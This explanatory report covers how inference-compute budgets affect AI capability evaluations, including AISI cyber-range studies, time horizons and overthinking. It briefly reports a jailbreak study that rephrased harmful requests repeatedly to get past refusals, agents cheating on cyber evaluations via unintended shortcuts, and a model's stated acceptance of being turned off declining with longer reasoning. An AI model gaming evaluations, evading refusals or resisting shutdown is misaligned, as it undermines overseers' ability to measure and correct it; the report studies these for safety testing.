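Running each task twice gives better information. In the example, the agent completes 47% of one-hour tasks. It succeeds in both runs 44% of the time, because it nearly always completes the easy tasks and nearly always fails the hard ones. If all the tasks were equally difficult, it would succeed in both runs only 22% of the time. Zhao shows how to use this difference to estimate the failure rate within tasks, and cites concurrent work that used repeated runs of METR's tasks and found rising failure rates.

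That method still assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an equivalent assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models, using tasks whose individual steps a program could check. In every experiment, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. The longer lists that the models had to read appeared to be the biggest cause. So an agent's chance of failing early can depend on how much work remains, which neither of Ord's formulas accounts for.

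For a safety tester, the half-life model is a reasonable rule of thumb for tasks somewhat longer or shorter than those an agent already completes about half the time. It is a poor basis for ruling out success on much longer tasks, because if those tasks vary in difficulty, the agent will complete more of them than a constant failure rate would predict. The tester may not know in advance which ones.

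### Why the average stays smooth

Mixed difficulty also explains how a benchmark score can rise smoothly when success on each task comes in a rush. Imagine a benchmark with five equal groups of tasks. The chance of success in one attempt is one in ten for the easiest group, one in a hundred for the next, and so on down to one in 100,000. The formula for pass@k then gives these results:

| Chance in one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
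|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Average** | **15%** | **35%** | **55%** | **75%** |

The average rises by 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in attempts, which would be a straight line on a logarithmic axis like the one in OpenAI's chart for o1. No group of tasks follows that line, because each goes from 10% to 63% to nearly 100%, and a new group starts to rise as an earlier one finishes. A forecaster could extend the average from 100 attempts to 10,000 and be right to the nearest percentage point, but the average would not show that a particular task had gone from 1% to 63%.

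The smoothness of the average depends on how widely tasks vary in difficulty. If every task had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the average would jump as suddenly as each task does. METR's data suggest that real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when an agent ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So on most of those tasks, the agent was either far above or far below the point where success becomes likely.

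Real benchmarks don't have such neatly spaced tasks, but their averages follow regular curves too. Brown and colleagues measured coverage, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of its attempts and so equals the average of pass@k over the benchmark. On most of the mathematics and programming benchmarks they tried, they could fit it with this formula:

ln(coverage) ≈ −a × k^(−b)

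Here k is again the number of attempts, and a and b are positive constants specific to the model and benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side is almost exactly the negative of the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.5, cutting that share to a tenth of its size would then take 100 times as many attempts. The fit was worse than for training scaling laws, and noticeably poor on a set of formal proofs.

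This law is puzzling at first, because the failure rate on a single problem falls much faster. That rate is (1 − p)ᵏ, so if p is 0.5, ten more attempts cut it by a factor of about 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this on 128 mathematics problems from the same study and on 159 harmful requests. Attackers had repeatedly put these requests to leading AI models in altered forms to get past their refusals. On each problem and each request, failure fell exponentially as expected, although the averages mostly followed a power law.

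They traced the difference to problems with a very small p. After a few hundred attempts, a model has solved nearly every problem with a p of 0.1, so almost all the remaining failures come from problems with a much smaller p. With more attempts, the model solves more of those too, but the problems left are even harder, so the average improves more and more slowly. In the simplest case, where the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth of the failures.

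Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. For large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). The smaller b is, the more the problems are concentrated near p = 0. The theorem also explains why one of Meta's Llama 3 models was an exception. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests, and the attackers' average success rose faster than any power law.

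One practical result is a forecast that takes less compute. The researchers fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculated the average curve from it, instead of extending the curve directly. In tests on artificial data, this cut the error in the estimated exponent by about a factor of ten.

With the fitted distribution, a tester can estimate how many unsolved problems more attempts would solve, but not which ones. If the tester makes 1,000 attempts at each problem, those with a p well below 0.001 will mostly have no successes, so the tester cannot distinguish between them by their success counts. If one of these problems is dangerous, the tester needs other evidence about it, such as partial progress.

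### Compute extrapolation

Anyone can make repeated attempts with any model, but models learn during training to use longer reasoning and teamwork among agents, and training limits how much they practice. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) proposes a way to measure compute extrapolation, the improvement that continues beyond that limit.

Tillman starts the measurement at the 99th percentile of compute used per training task, weighted by compute. This is the amount N for which 99% of all training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. The exact percentage isn't important, provided that nearly all the learning took place below N. The maximum used on any training task would be a bad starting point, since a single unusually long attempt could set it and the model would have learned little from that attempt.

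Tillman describes compute extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the improvement above N with the improvement expected from the curve below N.

Suppose N is a million tokens and a model solves 40% of tasks with that many. Its score had been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, so the earlier trend predicts 60% at 100 million. If the model reaches only 50%, it has made half the predicted gain, and its slope there is 0.5. If its score then stays at 50% however many more tokens it uses, its ceiling is 100 times N.

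Early reasoning models probably improved little when given more compute than they had in training. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reasoning Cache* that ordinary reinforcement learning discourages such improvement because a model earns a reward only if it finishes within the training limit, so it learns to stop by then. If it does continue, its text becomes longer than any it met in training, and it tends to repeat itself. *e3* (2025) trained a small model to try out and check several ideas before answering, and the model kept improving up to twice the training budget. Wu and colleagues report that other methods of this kind usually stopped helping at three or four times the training budget.

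Wu and colleagues' own method went further by dividing the work into stretches of reasoning no longer than those the model had practised. The model reasons for a while, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this on a budget of 16,000 tokens. On a mathematics contest from November 2025, it solved 40% of the problems at that budget and nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. The training also included starting from saved summaries, so the model had learned the one step it needed to repeat.

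Tillman thinks that leading developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. He also expects better memory management and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. AISI's results for models from late 2025 fit his account, but confirming it would also require the developers' training limits, which developers do not publish.

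Tillman argues that compute extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous abilities. Without extrapolation, a tester can run a model at its training limit and expect longer reasoning to add little. The developer has also seen the model use that budget many times in training, even if on other tasks. If the model can keep improving up to 1,000 times its training limit, it performs best at budgets for which the developer has almost no records, and nobody will have seen it succeed at the tasks that become feasible only beyond the training limit.

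Even a shallow slope could hide an important change. Suppose the average score rises by only two percentage points for each tenfold increase above N. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance commonly moves the score by more than that, so the curve would look like a plateau. Across 1,000 tasks that concern a safety team, however, each tenfold increase would add about 20 successes, some of which could be on tasks the model had hardly ever completed before.

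Outsiders can hardly measure any of this without knowing N. A bend in the performance curve is an unreliable sign of N, because the curve may also bend when the benchmark has few solvable tasks left, and a model with a slope near 1 would pass its training limit with no bend. The developer could calculate N from its training records. If it published N, outside testers could estimate the slope from their own runs and at least establish a lower bound on the ceiling.

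## Experiments that raise the inference budget

Outside testers do not know how much compute a model used per task in training, but they can give it a larger budget and see whether its score rises. AISI published several such experiments in 2026. They give good evidence that testers have underestimated recent models on some kinds of task, especially cyberattacks. The size of the underestimate depends heavily on the benchmark and the starting budget.

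### How the largest study worked

McFadyen and colleagues published the broadest of these experiments in June 2026. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They ran each model on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks for agents, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming tasks from real software projects. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions from many fields. In HealthBench, models respond to medical conversations, and a grader scores their responses against doctors' criteria.

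The researchers added data that AISI had already collected on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. The other is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones.

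A model that submits one answer and stops can't use a larger budget. The researchers therefore let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run on the main benchmarks, and after each one they prompted it to refine the answer or try something different. Each model had ten runs at each task. In five of them, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. A run of either kind counted as successful if any of its answers was correct.

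To save money, the researchers also ended a run when a second language model judged that the model had submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule stopped more than 90% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where it stopped 66%. Most runs therefore finished well before the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of the runs with feedback used all 30 million of their tokens.

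### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To find out how much ordinary tests miss, McFadyen and colleagues needed to know how large a budget other evaluators use. This was hard to establish, because 42 of the 61 sources they checked gave no token limit. Public tests on the two software benchmarks limit time or turns instead, so the researchers used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would use within those limits. They then measured how much the average score rose between the usual budget and their cap:

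| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
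| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The figure after each ± sign is the spread across models. On FrontierMath and HLE, it is nearly as large as the gain, so some models gained far more than 12 points and others gained little. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. Each problem is worth more than eight points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Newer models may also have been trained on some of these problems, since they come from the public part of the benchmark.

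The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. It shows that TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro had small gains for different reasons. On TerminalBench, the usual budget was already close to the cap, which left little room for a gain, but scores were still rising by about nine points per tenfold increase. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores barely changed as the budget increased.

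McFadyen and colleagues used a similar calculation to decide whether a curve was still rising when their tests stopped. They compared the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Suppose a model solves 64.0% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 65.5% with 10 million. Doubling the budget is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the slope is 1.5 ÷ 0.301, or about five percentage points per tenfold increase. The researchers described growth as weak if the slope was below one point.

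By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench and all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap. HealthBench scores had stopped rising for every model, and FrontierMath, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results. However, the cutoff is very small for the amount of data. A slope of one point means a rise of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, or three successes in 1,000 runs on a benchmark of 100 tasks with ten runs each. On FrontierMath, a single late success in 120 runs would put a model above the cutoff.

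In July, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. The June study had found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The results are compatible because the June study started from the usual budgets in the table, whereas the July figure also includes the gains between 1 million tokens and those budgets.

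A starting point is hard to choose for TerminalBench because each task has its own time limit. The limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that they correspond to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. The table uses 7.3 million tokens, the highest estimate, as its starting point. Most tasks have much shorter limits, so an ordinary TerminalBench score probably misses more than 1.3 points.

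The 25% is also probably a relative increase. AISI gives a corresponding figure of about 22% for HLE, with a cap of 5 million tokens. If that comparison also starts at 1 million tokens, the 22% can hardly be in percentage points, because the average gain from a much lower starting point of 64,000 tokens was only 12 points. Single runs solved 42% of the HLE questions at the cap, so a relative increase of 22% would mean that they had solved about 34% at 1 million tokens. On the software benchmarks, single runs solved about two-thirds of tasks at the cap, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 percentage points.

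### What the models did with the extra tokens

Much of the improvement came from letting models answer more than once. Between the first answer and the last, the share of successful runs rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on HLE. Telling the model whether each answer was right made a large difference on HLE, where further answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points against 13) and not statistically clear on the other three benchmarks.

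Results with feedback are a fair guide to some dangerous uses, because a program either runs or crashes, and an attacker soon learns whether a break-in has worked. They are a poor guide to open questions like those in HLE, since a person who already had the answer would not need the model. Even for the runs without feedback, the scoring was generous. The researchers counted a run as successful if it contained a correct answer at any point, though a user might not know which answer was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

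McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. On HLE, a single run of 5 million tokens solved 42% of the questions, while ten runs of 500,000 tokens solved 61% at least once. Splitting the budget gained about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, and only when the total budget was near the cap. With smaller totals, each of the ten runs ended before the model could make enough progress. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

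HealthBench seemed to benefit most from splitting, with success rising from 50% to 78%, but some of that gain probably comes from grading errors. A small language model graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. The researchers concluded that these errors would cancel out, because the scores were too high about as often as too low. That holds for an average, but a task counted as solved if any of the ten runs scored above a cutoff, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The same problem affects the 14-point gain from resubmitting answers. HLE does not have this weakness, because its grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check.

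All of these results come from one simple scaffold. The researchers did not try methods in which the agent explores several branches and drops the weak ones, or in which a separate checker guides the search. A flat curve therefore shows that more tokens had stopped helping with this scaffold, but they might still help with another. An attacker who adapts the scaffold to one target could score higher than any of these results.

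### Reach, efficiency and reliability

An average score can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it solves the same tasks more often. Suppose models A and B both score 50%. Model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 50% chance on every task. With five attempts at each task, A would still solve half of them, and B would solve about 97% of them at least once.

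McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by measuring how newer models improved on older ones, with a large budget for all of them. Reach is the share of tasks that a model "unlocks" by solving them in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of tokens that the model writes to solve an unlocked task, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves one. The table shows the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty:

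| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens written per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
| HLE | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | 49% fewer | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |

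Reach improved on every benchmark. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, it improved most on the harder tasks. The efficiency figures are harder to interpret because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. To account for this, the researchers recalculated the savings using only the tasks that every model could solve. The saving on the capture-the-flag tasks fell from 75% to 60%, and the savings on the other three benchmarks changed in size but remained.

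For a safety team, reach matters most, because it includes tasks that no earlier model could do. Requiring two successes excludes lucky results, which makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also hides rare successes that a persistent attacker could exploit. A model with a 10% chance of completing a cyber task in each run will succeed at least twice in five runs only 8% of the time. The task would usually count as out of reach, although someone who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

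AISI concluded from this research that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones do, though the evidence is strong on some benchmarks and weak on others. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, once models had begun to solve tasks, the scores of newer models rose faster with the budget. On HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, there was little relationship between how new a model was and how fast its score rose. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

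*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examined individual tasks in two agent evaluations and found that the tasks each model newly solved were hard to predict. It also found that a given task tends to need a similar number of tokens each time a model solves it in one long run. The chance of success on that task therefore rises from low to high over a fairly narrow range of token budgets, following an S-shaped curve.

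### Cyber tasks and simulated networks

The strongest evidence that ordinary budgets are too small comes from cybersecurity. In the March 2026 experiment, AISI and Irregular each tested models on their own private tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. Irregular limited turns instead, and let its agents take up to 1,000. Both organisations saw newer models keep improving with larger budgets, and the result is more convincing because their tasks and limits differed.

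AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves might shift with more data. It could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, though it used the same type of scaffold for old and new models. It also noted that METR's results suggested that scores on some software tasks might not keep rising in the same way. The small gains on SWE-Bench Pro three months later were consistent with that warning.

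Irregular proposed deciding how large a budget is worth paying for by calculating the average cost of a success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts that cost $2 each, 25% of attempts that cost $10, and 30% of attempts that cost $40. The average success then costs $100, $40 and $133, respectively. A criminal with many similar targets would choose the $10 budget because it has the lowest cost per success. A government with a single important target might prefer the $40 budget because it offers the best chance per attempt. A tester who stopped at $10 would miss the higher success rate at $40.

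Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the cap of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve with more tokens.

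AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no model had done before. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI takes this as evidence that a developer can noticeably raise a model's abilities without releasing a new model. The success on Cooling Tower supports that view. The improvement on The Last Ones is weaker evidence because ten attempts leave wide, overlapping ranges for the true success rate, from 7% to 65% for three successes and from 26% to 88% for six.

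McFadyen and colleagues tested the newer version, and its progress on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average that was still short of the maximum. With 32 steps and only a few runs, one extra step in a single run between 50 million and 100 million tokens would have put the slope above their cutoff, so the average did not rise by even that much. The oldest model tested on this range, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also levelled off, but at a low score. A flat curve near the maximum can mean that a model has completed nearly all of the test, and it gives little information about how the model would use more tokens against a larger network.

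AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI expected scores on The Last Ones to overstate what Mythos Preview could do to real companies, since that range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Zero Energy result reduces this concern for the Astra models because they succeeded against better security.

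Some recorded successes may not reflect real ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent can be scored as successful without carrying out the attack if it finds an unintended shortcut to the answer, and a larger budget may give it more time to look for shortcuts. Testers therefore need to check how a model succeeded, particularly when the success came late in a long run.

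### How many tokens a long task needs

A fixed budget affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared the time that a skilled person needs for a task with the number of tokens in the cheapest successful run by any model. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship roughly followed a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵉ

Here c is a constant, and the exponent e was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. For each task, AISI used the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so the trend is unlikely to come only from agents wasting tokens. It suggests that longer tasks require more computation from current models.

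Individual tasks varied widely around the trend, and the formula is unreliable outside the range of the data. If an agent needs 5 million tokens for an hour's work, the formula predicts that it will need between about 70 million and 200 million for a 40-hour week. AISI's own rule of thumb, millions of tokens for an hour and billions for a week, rises much faster. Actual runs can use far more tokens than the successful run that used the fewest, which may explain part of the difference. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

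A newer model can also need far fewer tokens than the trend suggests. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt with no more than 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 310,000 tokens per hour of human work. A tester who set a budget from the trend would have allowed this model more tokens than it needed, which wastes money but is safer than allowing too few.

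The longer tasks also make "more inference compute" ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost of running models is rising. If an agent spends $1 on a one-hour task and $10 on a ten-hour task, it spends the same amount per hour of human work. If it spends $10 on the one-hour task to improve its chance of success, it uses more compute for the same work. A higher cap on a set of tasks of different lengths allows both, and an average score does not show how much of the gain came from each.

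How an agent's cost compares with a human expert's matters for judging whether an attack is affordable. People also cost more when they work longer, so an agent may remain cheaper than a human expert even on a very long job. METR (2026) plots the performance of agents and people against spending and expects the agents' curves to flatten sooner on most current tasks. If so, agents have their greatest cost advantage at small and medium budgets, though METR adds that this could change.

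### How a cap changes time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress use time horizons, which also depend on the token cap. AISI has long calculated its cyber horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the cap to compare new models with old ones. Recent models also succeed so often without the cap that AISI could not calculate their uncapped horizons in May 2026.

For the best models in its July analysis, AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task at which they succeed 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Task length therefore grew about sevenfold with a twentyfold larger budget. If a lack of tokens had been the only obstacle, the power law would imply a rise of at least twentyfold. The models must also have failed for other reasons, or the test must have been too short to show the full rise.

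There is good reason to doubt the test. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI measured. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. For almost two-thirds of the tasks in the whole suite, the lengths are expert estimates rather than times from full attempts.

A horizon summarizes a fitted curve, so a model may still be able to solve tasks longer than its horizon. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt. It solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

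The cap can also make progress look slower. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 30 minutes at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens because it soon loses track of its work. A newer model, released a year later, has a horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The horizon has then doubled every six months at the smaller budget and about every two and a half months at the larger one.

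The real effect was smaller than in this example. For models released over the previous year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the smaller budget. The Decoder, a technology news site that covered the July results, reported doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had already fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, with the cap unchanged at 2.5 million tokens. The February estimate covered models since late 2024, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for the past year.

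Other groups' horizons have the same limitation. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeed half the time on cyber tasks that take an expert about three hours. The firm allowed the models 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The three-hour estimate is not directly comparable with AISI's 14 hours because the tasks, success threshold and budget all differ.

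A trend at a small fixed budget is useful for comparing models and roughly describes what people with little money can do, but it poorly predicts when a well-funded attacker will be able to complete a long operation. The trend at 50 million tokens is more relevant to that attacker, but it depends even more heavily on a few long tasks. To measure its slope accurately, AISI would need many more tasks that take an expert longer than 12 hours.

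## Experiments in which extra inference compute stops helping

Scores on some benchmarks stop rising long before the budget runs out, as HealthBench's did in AISI's June study, and in other experiments they fall. Safety testers need to know whether the limit comes from the model or the test. A larger budget adds no danger if the model has reached its own limit, but someone with a better set-up may get past a limit caused by the test.

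AISI's June study counted a right answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so it could hardly have detected a drop in performance. Several studies that score the final answer have found that extra compute can make performance worse.

### Agents that must keep working

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on General AgentBench, which combines search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks from seven older benchmarks and gives the agent the tools for all of them at once. To lengthen an attempt, the researchers stopped the agent from finishing and told it to continue until its accumulated text reached a set size. They started a new attempt for each size.

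The researchers plotted results for five of the models. Most improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start. The researchers define the plateau as the budget beyond which they can no longer detect a statistically significant gain. For Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, they put it at 112,000 tokens on 189 search tasks. This is thin evidence of a ceiling, because each task had only one run per budget. The lower confidence bound on the change from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens was −4.5 percentage points, so they could not show a gain, though there may have been one.

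These budgets measure the length of the text at the end of a run, whereas AISI counted every token the model processed. An agent that rereads everything at each turn and reaches 128,000 tokens after 50 equal turns has processed about 3.3 million in total. AISI's long runs continued beyond roughly 128,000 tokens of text by summarising older turns. Li and colleagues also tried summaries, and separately feedback from GPT-5, with two models. The curves still flattened or fell, though Li and colleagues didn't test newer methods of compressing an agent's history. The ceiling is plausible for these models, but AISI saw models from around November 2025 make good use of much larger budgets.

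### Overthinking

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. They cut off the reasoning of five small open models at every step and made each model answer from what it had written so far. On six benchmarks of questions about images, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average.

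Stopping at the first correct answer isn't possible in practice without already knowing the answer. Checking for a correct answer at every step also gives the model many chances to be right by luck, much as pass@k does. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, but the models reached and then lost a correct answer on 24% of free-form questions, compared with 11% of multiple-choice ones. Simple rules for stopping early saved tokens but did not reduce the harmful overthinking in which models lose a correct answer.

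*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems at 32 compute budgets. When a model tried to finish early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the limit, they forced it to answer.

| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
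| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

R1-32B gained 8.7 points when its budget doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 7.3 points at the next doubling and only 1.1 at the last. This levelling off is plausible because early reasoning models generally improved little beyond the lengths used in training.

The fall in accuracy after 12,000 tokens is much less convincing. For R1-32B it is 0.9 points, or about half of one problem. Zhou and colleagues also report that between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 24 answers changed from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. With one answer per problem, as they describe, that would mean 55 fewer correct answers out of 60, so the counts and the accuracy figures cannot both be right.

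They also found that when R1-32B determined the length of its own answers, the long ones were less often correct. But models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them, so the length may be a result of the difficulty. More usefully, they found that on a separate set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest group and about 7,500 for the hardest.

### Tasks that mislead a model that reasons for longer

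In inverse scaling, a model performs worse as something that normally helps, such as model size or reasoning length, increases. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to provoke it. In one task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

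In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding a few examples of real students and their grades largely fixed this, so the models could do the task but started from poor assumptions.

On logic puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on how the researchers varied its length. They sampled five answers to each puzzle, and the longer answers were less accurate for all three models they examined in detail. When they instead asked for more reasoning, o3's results were noisy, and Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered. Raising a model's reasoning budget is closer to asking for more reasoning, so the comparison of long and short answers probably overstates the harm from extra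 compute.

Gema and colleagues found no inverse scaling on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy when a task contains tempting distractions, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary tasks contain them. They also tested models' stated attitudes on questions relevant to safety. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Answers changed little for most other models and questions. Gema and colleagues recommend running safety tests at many reasoning lengths, since a model's stated attitudes may differ between them.

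### Effort settings on newer models

Most developers now let users choose a reasoning effort, such as "low" or "high", instead of a number of tokens. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared these settings on eight recent models and four benchmarks. Higher effort usually raised the average score. On problems from the 2026 AIME, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 76% at low effort to 97% at the highest setting tested. Results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench (the TerminalBench of AISI's study, in a newer version) were less regular:

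| Model | Low effort | High effort | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 78% | 81% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56% | 64% | 70% |

Sol's drop came from failing eight tasks that it had solved at high effort, while solving five that it had failed. Each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. These failures may be due to chance rather than too much effort, because each task had only one run per setting. Sol's result changed on 13 of the 89 tasks, or about 15%, and in METR's data, agents that repeated a task at the same setting had mixed results on 17% of tasks.

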